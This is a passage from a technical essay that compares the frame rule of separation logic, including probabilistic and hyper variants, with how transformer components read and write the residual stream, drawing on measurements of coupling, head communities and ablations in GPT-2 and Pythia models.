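| One toss, copied | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Each coin is fair in both programs, so "X is fair ∧ Y is fair" is true of both. "X is fair * Y is fair" is true only of the first program, where each pair has probability ½ · ½. In the second, the pair 0, 1 has probability 0 instead of ¼. A run that ends with 0, 0 could have come from either program, because independence is a property of the whole distribution.

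Now let a program turn the first coin over:

```
from    {X is fair}               X := 1 − X   {X is fair}
infer   {X is fair * Y is fair}   X := 1 − X   {X is fair * Y is fair}
```

If the coins are independent at the start, they still are afterwards. The inferred triple does not apply to copied coins, because they do not satisfy its precondition.

As with heaps, the rule fails if triples ignore faults. Jereb and Simpson (2025), in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, give this example:

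```
from    {true}                    X := X mod 2   {X is 0 or 1}
infer   {true * Y is 0 or 1}      X := X mod 2   {X is 0 or 1 * Y is 0 or 1}   -- wrong
```

In the example of the copied coins, the assertion `true` mentions no variable, so it does not restrict how X and Y are related, and the second precondition holds. The command leaves both coins unchanged, since 0 and 1 stay the same mod 2. But the postcondition now requires X and Y to be independent, which they are not. The problem is that the precondition does not mention a variable that the command reads.

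In their original frame rule, Barthe and colleagues exclude this inference with side conditions. There are three:

- The command does not modify any variable in the frame.
- The postcondition mentions only variables that the command may read before writing to them, variables that it always writes to before reading, and variables from a further set T that the prover chooses.
- The precondition guarantees that the variables in T, and those that the command may read before writing to them, have defined values.

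The example breaks the third condition because `true` does not guarantee that X has a value. The original logic also restricts programs by separating deterministic variables from probabilistic ones. Loops may depend only on deterministic variables and must have a bounded number of iterations.

Jereb and Simpson keep only the first side condition, which is the same as in the rule for heaps. In their version, a state can leave some variables without a value, and reading such a variable is a fault. The state that gives no variable a value satisfies `true`, but X := X mod 2 faults there. Since triples again exclude faults, {true} X := X mod 2 {X is 0 or 1} is false.

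From this, they derive a property that they call relative tightness. Once we know the initial values of the variables in P, the rest of the initial state gives no further information about the final values of the variables in Q. The frame rule follows in three steps:

1. Since P * F is true at the start, the variables in F are independent of those in P.
2. By relative tightness, the final values of the variables in Q depend only on the initial values of those in P and on the command's own random choices. They are therefore independent of the initial values of the variables in F.
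3. The command does not modify the variables in F, so their final values are the same as their initial ones, and Q * F is true at the end.

The two sides of * may share a variable if its value is certain, because a constant is independent of everything, including itself. This makes the separate class of deterministic variables unnecessary. Jereb and Simpson define truth and prove the frame rule for programs with unrestricted loops, but they do not yet have a full set of proof rules for such programs. Jereb checked that the original paper's cryptographic examples also work in the new setting, under the old restrictions on programs.

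The simple form of the rule was already known for functional programs, which do not modify variables. *Lilac* (Li, Ahmed and Holtzen 2023) defines an operation that combines independent probability spaces the way • combines disjoint heaps. Its frame rule is identical to the one for heaps.

### Reachable outcomes and several runs

Some logics change the meaning of a triple so much that local commands and fault-free preconditions are no longer enough for a frame rule, or no longer suitable. Outcome separation logic can express that a particular result is reachable, which is useful for proving that a bug exists. For example, it can express that allocating on the empty heap may return address 1. Adding a frame that already occupies address 1 makes this claim false, even when the allocator may choose any free address. *Outcome Separation Logic* (Zilberstein, Saliling and Silva, 2024) solves the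 problem by requiring a triple to hold for every possible allocator, so no specification can guarantee a particular address.

Their preconditions do not have to rule out faults, so an analysis can follow one path through a program and ignore the others. If a precondition is unsafe, the only valid postcondition is one that allows any result, including a fault. Such a triple stays valid when a frame is added, because its postcondition guarantees nothing about the frame.

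*Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) presents a logic for claims about several runs at once, such as the claim that two runs with the same public input produce the same public output, whatever the secret input was. Assertions describe sets of states, and the new separating conjunction splits every state in the set. Gospodinov and colleagues count a triple as true only if it remains true with every permitted frame, rather than deriving the frame rule from locality. They prove that it is enough to check frames that describe one state at a time. A frame may not claim that some state exists, because the command might never finish and so never reach that state.

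### Four requirements

These logics differ in what they count as a state, but a useful frame rule needs four things:

1. **A way to split the state.** Heaps split by address, permissions by share, random states by variable, and the user's view of a set by number.
2. **A combination defined only for compatible parts.** Integers under addition lack this, because any two integers can be added. The frame rule is sound for the function that adds 5, but it guarantees little. From 3 + 4 the function produces 12, and nothing about 12 identifies 4 as the part that the function left alone.
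3. **Local actions.** What an action does to its own part must not depend on the rest, and the rest must stay the same. If the frame is known in advance, it is enough that the action preserves the assertion about it.
4. **A fault, or some other sign, when an action leaves its part.** On a heap, the sign is an access to a missing cell. In Jereb and Simpson's logic, it is an attempt to read a variable that has no value. Without such a sign, a triple about one part of the state could be true of an action that also depends on another part or changes it.

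## What a transformer component reads and writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which many components read from and add to the same vectors. These vectors play a role similar to a program's heap, so we can ask whether a component has a footprint in them and whether a frame rule could guarantee that the rest of their contents stays the same.

One search of preprints and one of the wider web found no published frame rule for a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. The closest work found was *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024), which gives axioms for when an explanation of a network's inner workings counts as correct. It uses ideas from program analysis but does not address what a component leaves unchanged. The comparison with the four requirements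 below is therefore an original analysis, and no published work has tested it.

### Tokens, attention heads and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of d numbers, where d is 768 in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Each layer then adds to it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every possible next token.

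Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every component reads the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions, and 3,072 neurons, which work on one position at a time. The neurons of a layer together are called an MLP. With z for the stream at the current position and z₁, z₂ and so on for the streams at the positions up to and including it, the two kinds of component do the following:

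```
head      z := z + W_O (a₁ W_V z₁ + a₂ W_V z₂ + …)
neuron    z := z + g(r · z + b) w
```

The matrix W_V turns each stream vector into a value of 64 numbers. The head averages these values with the weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and W_O turns the average back into a vector of 768 numbers. To find the weights, the head computes a query W_Q z from the current position and a key W_K zᵢ from each position. A position receives more weight when its key has a larger dot product with the query. A neuron measures how far z points in the direction r, adds a constant b, applies a fixed function g, and writes w multiplied by the result.

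All the heads in a layer read the same vectors. In most current models, the neurons read the stream after the heads have added their writes to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) also describes models in which heads and neurons read at the same time.

Each component adds to the stream without overwriting it, so at any point z is exactly the sum of the starting vector and every write so far. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses this equation to trace what each component receives from each earlier one.

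Components often need to read what others have written. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. At the position of "Obama", a head in an early layer can write that the previous token was "Barack". At the second "Barack", a head in a later layer can find this record and copy "Obama" as its prediction. Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head and found such heads only in models with at least two layers of attention. The two heads work together only because the later one reads directions that the earlier one writes. The footprints in a working transformer therefore cannot all be separate, just as the procedures in a program cannot all have private memory.

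### What one head leaves unchanged

The matrix W_O has 64 columns, each a vector of 768 numbers. Whatever a head computes, its write is a combination of these columns. It therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, the head's write subspace. Let N be the projection that removes this subspace and keeps everything orthogonal to it, so that N W_O = 0. If u is the average that the head has computed, then

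> N(z + W_O u) = Nz + N W_O u = Nz

At least 704 of the 768 dimensions therefore stay the same, for every input. The statement is exact apart from rounding. (GPT-2 also adds a constant vector after the heads of each layer, which we can treat as a separate write.)

The dimensions that stay the same need not be individual numbers in the vector. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and a component can write only along (1, 1, 0):

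```
before    (5, 2, 7)
write     (3, 3, 0)
after     (8, 5, 7)
```

The third number is still 7, and the difference between the first two is still 3. Any fact that depends only on these two quantities remains true. But a component that reads only the first number now gets 8 instead of 5.

The write subspace works like a modifies clause. It limits what the head can change on every run, and we can calculate it from the weights without running the model. Reasoning about this subspace is in one respect easier than reasoning about pointers, because its directions are the same in every state.

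However, the same argument guarantees almost nothing about a whole layer. Twelve heads write to 64 dimensions each, so if their write subspaces are independent, together they span all 768 dimensions of the stream, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. A single neuron writes along one direction and leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged, but a layer has 3,072 neurons, and any 768 with independent write directions span the whole stream.

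In networks where g returns 0 for every negative number, a neuron with a negative input writes nothing. The layer then has a smaller write subspace for that particular model input, but one has to run the model to find out which neurons write nothing. In GPT-2, g is a smooth function that is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every neuron writes at least a little.

### Dividing the stream into parts

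A frame rule needs a way to split the state. Orthogonal subspaces provide one, because we can write any state z as a part inside a subspace plus a part orthogonal to it, and changing one part does not alter the other. But a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions.

Many researchers believe that models represent far more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a direction that stands for some concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the superposition hypothesis. The directions of so many features cannot all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly orthogonal.

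We can calculate how much overlap is unavoidable among n unit vectors in d dimensions by starting with an n × n table of the cosines of the angles between each pair.

1. The table is a matrix with at most d nonzero eigenvalues, because the vectors lie in d dimensions. None of the eigenvalues is negative, and they add up to n, the sum of the ones on the diagonal.
2. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when d of them equal n/d. It is therefore at least d · (n/d)², or n²/d.
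3. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. The diagonal contributes n, so the squared cosines of the n(n − 1) other entries add up to at least n²/d − n.
4. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives an average squared cosine of at least (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

At least one pair must reach the average, so for n > d

> largest |cosine|  ≥  √( (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane it is ½, and three arrows 120 degrees apart attain it exactly. For 7,680 directions in 768 dimensions it is about 0.034, so at least one pair has an angle of about 88 degrees or less. As the number of directions grows, the bound approaches 1/√768, or about 0.036. Wang proves that directions chosen at random have this same root-mean-square cosine, so even the best arrangement of very many directions has about as much overlap, on average, as a random one.

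Small overlaps between features can add up. If a component reads one feature while 30 others are present at the same strength, and each has a cosine of 0.034 with it, their contributions could total 1.02 times that of the feature itself. If their signs are random, the total is typically only about 0.19 times. Models can therefore tolerate a lot of overlap if few features are present at once. A frame rule, however, must hold for every frame, including those in which many features are present and their contributions add up.

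Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which can also happen when there are no more features than neurons. But components outnumber the stream's dimensions whether or not the hypothesis is true. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small cannot all have orthogonal write directions, and by the same formula some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.031. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and about as many neurons have yet to read it.

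One could still group the components and give each group its own subspace. GPT-2 small has room for 12 groups with 64 dimensions each. The architecture does not impose such a division, so finding out whether a trained model has one, even approximately, requires measurement.

### Adding two writes

Separation logic combines two heaps only if they have no address in common, whereas any two vectors can be added. If one head writes 3 along some direction in the residual stream and another writes 4 along it, the stream contains 7 there, and nothing indicates that the two writes overlapped.

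This is not a data race, because addition gives the same result in either order. But a later component that reads the 7 receives only the total, not the 3 and the 4, and the equation for z as a sum of writes does not help it separate them. The earlier example of integers under addition had the same problem. A researcher can recover the separate terms by recording every write during a run.

### Normalization and locality

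The formulas for heads and neurons above omit normalization. Before a component reads the stream, the transformer rescales the whole vector to a standard length. This keeps the numbers in a convenient range, but it makes every reading depend on everything in the stream.

For example, take a stream with two dimensions and a component that reads only the first. Normalization divides the vector by its length:

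| Stream | Length | Normalized | What the component reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The first number is 3 in both cases, but the reading changes from 0.6 to 1 because something else has changed the second number, so the component is not local. Real models also multiply by constants, and GPT-2 subtracts the average of the 768 numbers before dividing. These steps are linear, so one can move them into the weights of the neighbouring components, and only the division by the length cannot be moved.

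The size of the effect depends on the new write's length relative to the rest of the stream. A write orthogonal to z and a tenth as long increases the stream's length by a factor of √1.01, so every reading shrinks by about 0.5 per cent. An orthogonal write as long as z shrinks every reading by 29 per cent. Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 2 and 0, and therefore weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If another component adds a write as long as z at every position, in a direction that the head doesn't read, the queries and keys both shrink by a factor of √2, ignoring any constants in them. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so the scores become 1 and 0, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27.

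All readings at a position shrink or grow by the same factor, so their signs and ratios stay the same.

Descriptions of the residual stream usually omit normalization. Elhage and colleagues omit it because it can be merged into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". Barez and colleagues justify the same simplification for a fixed input, and Liang and colleagues treat normalization as part of each component's write. These approaches are reasonable for dividing a single run into contributions, since the scaling factor in that run is known. But a frame rule compares runs with different frames, and the scaling factor changes between those runs.

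### Reading without faults

The frame rule for heaps depends on programs faulting when they access a missing cell, but a transformer has no counterpart to one. Reading a direction in which no component has written gives 0, an ordinary value, rather than causing a fault.

Suppose a component adds the first two numbers of the stream and writes the result to the third:

```
(3, 0, 0)   becomes   (3, 0, 3)
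(3, 4, 0)   becomes   (3, 4, 7)
```

If we test the component only on vectors whose second number is 0, it appears to copy the first number to the third, because reading the second number returns 0 and raises no error. If the first number is 3, a frame rule would let us change the second number from 0 to 4 and conclude that the third is still 3, which is false. With heap cells, the test would have faulted on a state without the second cell, so the original triple would have been false too.

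Faults need not occur in the machine, which makes this obstacle less serious. In concurrent separation logic, ownership exists only in the proof. For a transformer, one could declare a subspace for each component and reject any component whose weights respond to a direction outside its subspace. The component in the example has a nonzero weight on the second number, so it would fail this check without any test runs.

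### A frame rule without normalization

If we leave out normalization and add such a check, a single head satisfies a frame rule. Let U be a subspace that contains the head's write subspace and its read subspace, the directions that W_Q, W_K and W_V respond to. These three matrices and the output matrix W_O each contribute at most 64 dimensions, so U needs at most 256.

In this logic, a state consists of a subspace and one vector in that subspace for each position. Two states combine only if their subspaces are orthogonal, and combining them adds their vectors at each position. This operation obeys the four laws of a separation algebra. The head counts as faulting on any state whose subspace does not contain U.

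Now split the stream at each position into v, the part in U, and w, the part orthogonal to U. Since the head's matrices do not respond to w, the queries, keys and values are the same with or without it. So is the write, which we can call Δ(v). It lies in U, and therefore

> z + Δ(z) = (v + Δ(v)) + w

The head changes its own part in a way that depends only on that part, and w stays the same. This is the locality condition, and the frame rule follows from it. In GPT-2 small, a single head leaves at least 512 dimensions for the frame. But the model has 144 heads, and at most three heads with 256-dimensional footprints could be separate from one another. The neurons of one layer can together read and write in all 768 dimensions, which leaves no dimensions for a frame.

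With normalization, the head divides by the length of z, √(|v|² + |w|²), so its behaviour depends on the rest of the stream only through the length of w at each position. The frame rule would still hold for frames whose length is known in advance, which would make it similar to the context-aware rule for search trees.

### Transformers built by hand

Some researchers choose a transformer's weights by hand to prove that transformers can carry out a particular algorithm. They have to decide where in the residual stream to store each value, so they face the same problems as a programmer who manages memory.

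Normalization can also make a head match the wrong position. One common construction stores the number x as the four entries (x, 1, −x, −1). Rescaling them preserves x, which is still the ratio of the first entry to the second. A head can then find a position in the text by comparing a query with the stored position numbers. If a perfect match scores 1, a query for position 3 scores 0.990 at position 2 and 0.997 at position 4. But if the stream at position 3 also holds other data with a tenth of the vector length of these four entries, normalization reduces the score there to 0.995, and position 4 becomes the best match. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, describes the general problem and solves it by changing the architecture so that a mask removes everything except the four relevant entries before normalization.

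Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use the same kind of mask. They study transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Because components only add to the stream, a value left over from one pass would corrupt the next. They therefore prove that layers can perform the basic operations of memory management:

| Operation | How a layer does it |
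|---|---|
| Allocate and write | It adds the value at entries that are still 0. |
| Read | It masks out all other entries and normalizes the rest. |
| Delete | It reads the value and adds its negative. |
| Overwrite | It adds the negative of the old value and the new value together. |

This form of deletion works only if the stored value already has the standard length, so that the read returns it exactly. To delete other values, the next layer repeats the original computation with all signs reversed, which works only if the inputs to that computation are still in the stream.

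Their test for whether two numbers x and y are equal needs a temporary cell. The layer writes x − y to this cell and then reads it through the mask. Normalizing a single number leaves only its sign, which is 1, 0 or −1. The neurons write 1 to a result cell if the sign is 0, and 0 otherwise. The next layer computes y − x and adds it to the temporary cell.

| Step | Temporary cell, x = 5, y = 3 | Result | Temporary cell, x = y = 5 | Result |
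|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write x − y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test the sign | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A result of 0 can mean that the numbers differ or that the test has not run. Reading the result before the test runs causes no fault, so the designer has to make sure that no layer does this. Merrill and Sabharwal build integer division from such steps in seven layers, and the last layer clears the remaining temporary values.

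They list two differences between their transformers and real ones. One is the mask, and the other is that their attention heads give all their weight to the highest-scoring positions, whereas ordinary heads give every position some weight. Ignoring lower-scoring positions also makes overlapping directions less harmful. *The Transformer Cookbook* has a lookup in which the stored addresses have cosines of up to ¼ with one another. The correct position scores at least ¾ and the others at most ¼, so a head that picks only the best match retrieves exactly the right value. An ordinary head would mix in a little from every other position.

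*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) assigns the entries of the stream to named fields, five of which record facts such as whether the simulated machine has halted. Every entry is either 1 or −1 before and after each step, so the vector always has the same length there, and dividing by that length would have the same effect whatever the fields contain. A neuron checks k chosen entries against a pattern. Its constant is 1 − k, so the total is 1 if all k entries match and at most −1 otherwise, and g turns negative totals into 0. The neuron's output does not depend on the other entries. To change an entry from −1 to 1, the neuron adds 2. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) also treats the stream as a record, with an address slot and a value slot for each pending write to memory.

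In all these designs, the designer plans the separation. Vector addition allows two layers to use the same entries, but the proofs show that they never do so by accident. Trained models have no such plan, though Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete information. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, and some heads mostly attend to their own position and write the negative of what they read there. The researchers caution that these components may delete information only in certain circumstances.

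Researchers can also add a hand-built part to a trained model. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story generator into 40 extra layers and placed them before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a conversational model. They widened the stream and filled the new entries of Qwen's matrices with zeros, so that Qwen's components neither read nor write the added dimensions. Qwen's normalization divides by the root mean square of the entries, which falls when zeros are added, so they rescaled the normalization weights to compensate.

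On ordinary text, every part of the added circuit outputs exactly zero, so Qwen's computation is the same as before, apart from rounding. When the generator writes a story, a flag prevents Qwen's layers from adding anything to the stream. But Qwen's attention heads still store keys for the story's characters, so Qwen's later computations can depend on them.

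## Measured overlap between components in trained models

The designer of a hand-built transformer decides which part of the residual stream each layer uses, but whether the components of a trained model use separate parts has to be measured. Apart from the effects of normalization, a head's write leaves what a later component reads unchanged only if that component's read subspace is orthogonal to the head's write subspace. Wang used only the weights to compare these subspaces for every pair of components in seven models, and calls the result a communication map.

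### The coupling coefficient

Let W be the matrix with which one component writes to the stream, and R the matrix with which a later component reads it. The coupling coefficient is

> C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product RW describes what reaches the reader from the writer. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives a number between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues introduced this score for pairs of heads, and Wang extended it to neurons and to the matrices for tokens and positions.

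For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writer's direction and the reader's. Here are three writers and a neuron that reads only the first number of a three-dimensional stream:

| Writer's direction | C | What the neuron reads from a write of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of heads has three coefficients, one each for the later head's queries, keys and values. In all three, W is the earlier head's matrix, W_O W_V. For the keys, R is W_Qᵀ W_K, because a key affects the later head only to the extent that some query can match it.

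C is 0 exactly when RW = 0. Every direction the writer can write in is then orthogonal to every direction the reader responds to, so the write cannot affect the reader directly. It may still affect the reader indirectly, because a third component can read the write and pass the information on, and any write can change the length by which normalization divides.

Wang's result about the cosines of random directions extends to C, so the average of C² over random orientations is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. The squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. C² is an average of such squared cosines, weighted by how strongly each component uses each direction, so its average is also 1/d. In GPT-2 small, this again gives a chance level of about 0.036 for C.

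A reader can receive most of a write even when their coefficient is at chance level. For example, a component that read all 768 dimensions equally would receive every write in full, but its C with any writer would be exactly 1/√768. Only a coefficient of 0 guarantees that the write falls outside the reader's footprint.

### Coupled and avoidant heads

Wang compares the C² of each pair of heads with the values that random rotations of one head would produce. A pair is super-coupled if its C² is at least two standard deviations above the average for such rotations, and avoidant if it is at least two below. The seven models are three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the shares of super-coupled and avoidant pairs for some of the seven models.

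| Model | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, before training | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three columns, between 70 and 89 per cent of each trained model's head pairs are super-coupled or avoidant. The avoidant pairs are more interesting for a frame rule, because their subspaces are closer to orthogonal than expected by chance. Training produces this avoidance. In Pythia-160m, many pairs were already super-coupled after 1,000 training steps, but only 7 per cent were avoidant in their values and none in their keys. By the end of training, these shares were 63 and 27 per cent. Wang leaves open why avoidance is most common for values, which carry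 the information a head copies.

However, avoidant heads are far from separate. For one pair of GPT-2 heads that Wang examined in detail, exact orthogonality would be 36 standard deviations below chance. The typical avoidant pair in GPT-2's keys is only 8 below. If its random rotations vary as much as those of the examined pair, its C² is still about 78 per cent of the chance level. The examined pair is super-coupled, at 15.7 standard deviations above chance, but its C² is only about 1.4 times the chance level. Neither effect is large, but the statistical evidence for both is strong because the random values vary so little.

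Most pairs of neurons overlap about as much as expected by chance, but some overlap far more. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs in which one neuron is in an earlier layer than the other. Of these, 140,927 have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance, and 2,066 have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. The neurons in these 2,066 pairs also tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

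A list of the strong connections would still not be a footprint, because there are so many weak ones. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small comes after 33,792 neurons in earlier layers. If they all wrote with equal strength and random signs, each at the chance-level cosine of 0.036 to the last neuron's read direction, their combined effect on its reading would typically be 6.6 times that of a single write exactly along that direction.

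### Ablating a community of heads

Components could also form separate groups, with many connections inside each group and none between groups. To look for such groups in GPT-2 small, Wang compared each connection with others of the same kind between heads equally far apart, and kept only those that stood out. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 layers.

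About half of the connections between heads cross from one of these communities to another. This estimate comes from the modularity, which is the share of connections that fall inside communities minus the share that random linking would put there. The modularity is 0.283, and random linking would put about a fifth of the connections inside communities of these sizes, assuming all heads have similar numbers of connections. Adding the two gives about half of the connections inside communities.

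One community of 30 heads contains all five copying heads, or induction heads, that Wang identified from their behaviour. To test whether copying depends on this community, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens twice in a row. The model can predict the second block only by copying from the first. Its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, averages 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second. The difference of 12.40 nats measures how well the model copies.

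Wang then ablated sets of heads by fixing each head's output at its average:

| Heads ablated | Number | Copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 nats |
| A head that attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 nats |
| The rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 nats |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 nats |
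| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 nats |

Random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of only 1.9 per cent. The community is therefore a fair approximation to the set of heads needed for copying, and Wang found it from the weights alone. The community also does more than copying, since the rise of 0.51 nats on ordinary text means that the probability of the correct token falls, on average, by a factor of about 1.7.

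Ablating the previous-token head removes 1.9 per cent of copying and ablating the 24 others removes 13.5 per cent, but ablating all 25 together removes 72.9 per cent. Some of these heads can evidently do the same work as others. The model may therefore depend on a head even if ablating it alone changes nothing, since the result may be different when another head is missing too. Later heads can also compensate for an ablated one during the same run, which makes its usual contribution look smaller than it is.

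Copying in GPT-2 small also depends on neurons. The 1,000 neurons most strongly coupled to the induction heads account for 19.5 per cent of copying, compared with 0.1 per cent for random sets. The top 100 account for less than 1 per cent, so adding a short list of neurons would not complete the footprint.

The result holds in other models, but with larger communities. In GPT-2 medium, the five induction heads account for only 4.7 per cent of copying, and a community of 47 heads accounts for 93.4 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating it removes 97.1 per cent of copying, while ablating equally large random sets of heads outside it removes 2.9 per cent. Even if such a community were separate from the other heads, a frame rule for it would be of limited use because the community includes almost half of the model's heads.

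### Deleting two directions

Wang also looked for the part of the residual stream that copying uses. The method has three steps:

1. For any direction in the stream, add up its squared coupling with the matrices of all the heads and with the model's input and output matrices.
2. Find the ten perpendicular directions with the largest totals.
3. Of these, keep the two that are most strongly coupled to information about position, relative to information about which token is present.

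Pythia models have no position vectors in their weights, so Wang estimated the positional information from activations. Wang then removed the two directions from the stream before every layer and the final prediction.

| Model | Copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Copying lost with two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 nats | 1.3% |
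| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 nats | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 nats | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 nats | 0.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 nats | 0.2% |

Copying thus depends on two directions out of as many as 4,096, but these directions also matter for ordinary text. Even the smallest rise in loss, 1.3 nats, divides the average probability of the correct token by 3.7, and a rise of 9.7 nats divides it by more than 16,000. The two directions are closer to a global variable than to private memory. This is partly because the method's first two steps select directions that many heads share.

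In GPT-2 small, ablating the community of 30 heads removes slightly more copying than deleting the two directions and adds only a third as much loss on ordinary text. Copying is therefore easier to isolate as a group of heads than as a part of the residual stream, at least in this model.

The table omits GPT-Neo-125M, which Wang excluded because deleting two random directions already removed 60 to 98 per cent of its copying, so no choice of directions could stand out. Without the random controls, almost any two directions would have looked like the footprint of copying. Ablating random heads from outside the relevant community also removed 63.5 per cent. Wang links this fragility to the model's residual stream, where a single dimension accounts for 43 per cent of the variance.

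### Overlap counted in dimensions

The coupling coefficient gives more weight to directions that a component uses strongly, but a frame rule also has to cover the weak directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a measure that treats all directions in a subspace equally.

It is based on principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For two subspaces with 64 dimensions, the projection kernel is

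> PK = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₆₄

PK is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 64 if they are identical. If each subspace is spanned by 64 coordinate axes, PK is the number of axes they share.

For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the average overlap is 64²/768, or about 5.3, and the formula from Yamagiwa and his co-authors gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. Two random heads therefore overlap about as much as if they shared five dimensions and are almost certainly not orthogonal, so training has to separate the heads if the model is to have separate ones.

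In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and the coupling coefficient rank head pairs similarly overall, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among the pairs in the top 3 per cent by either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19, so the two measures rank the strongest connections very differently. Both are 0 under exact separation, when the read and write subspaces are orthogonal, so the choice between them matters only if one accepts an approximate footprint.

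Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures on a known group of 36 heads that help GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. Ranking pairs of heads by the projection kernel identified this group more accurately than ranking them by the coupling coefficient, with an average score of 0.395 against 0.265, where 1 would be perfect.

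But some connections that earlier experiments found in this group have small projection kernels, such as the connection from the induction heads to the keys of a head that helps the model avoid repeating "John". A footprint that ignored small overlaps could therefore leave out connections that the model uses.

### Parts that cut across heads

A head may be the wrong unit for a footprint. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide a model's weight matrices into simpler parts without assuming that each part belongs to one head or neuron. Each part, which they call a subcomponent, reads one direction and writes one direction. They train the subcomponents to meet these conditions:

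- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed for any given input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the model's output nearly the same.

For the last condition, training searches for the removals that would do the most damage. This resembles requiring the frame rule to hold for every frame, and it is stricter than ablating components one at a time, which can miss heads that perform the same function. But the condition applies to one input at a time, so which subcomponents matter can change with the input. A heap command's footprint also depends on the state, but there the precondition specifies which states the proof covers.

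In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents of the attention layers typically span several heads. One such distributed behaviour is attending to the previous token. They report that it uses non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit, the matrices that determine what heads copy and where they write it. This is the most direct evidence here for something like separate memory within a trained model, but it concerns only one behaviour. They also compare subspaces with a similarity score that takes account of the data, so subspaces with a low score can still overlap in directions that are rarely active in the data.

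Yamagiwa and colleagues, by contrast, found that heads with the same function in GPT-2 small tend to have overlapping subspaces. The two studies used different models, units and measures, so their results do not conflict, but they do not support a general rule that similar heads use separate parts of the stream.

### Heads that write positions

A component's weights limit what it can write, and its activations on real text show what it does write. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict each attention head's output from its average behaviour towards each kind of token, then look for heads that depart from the prediction.

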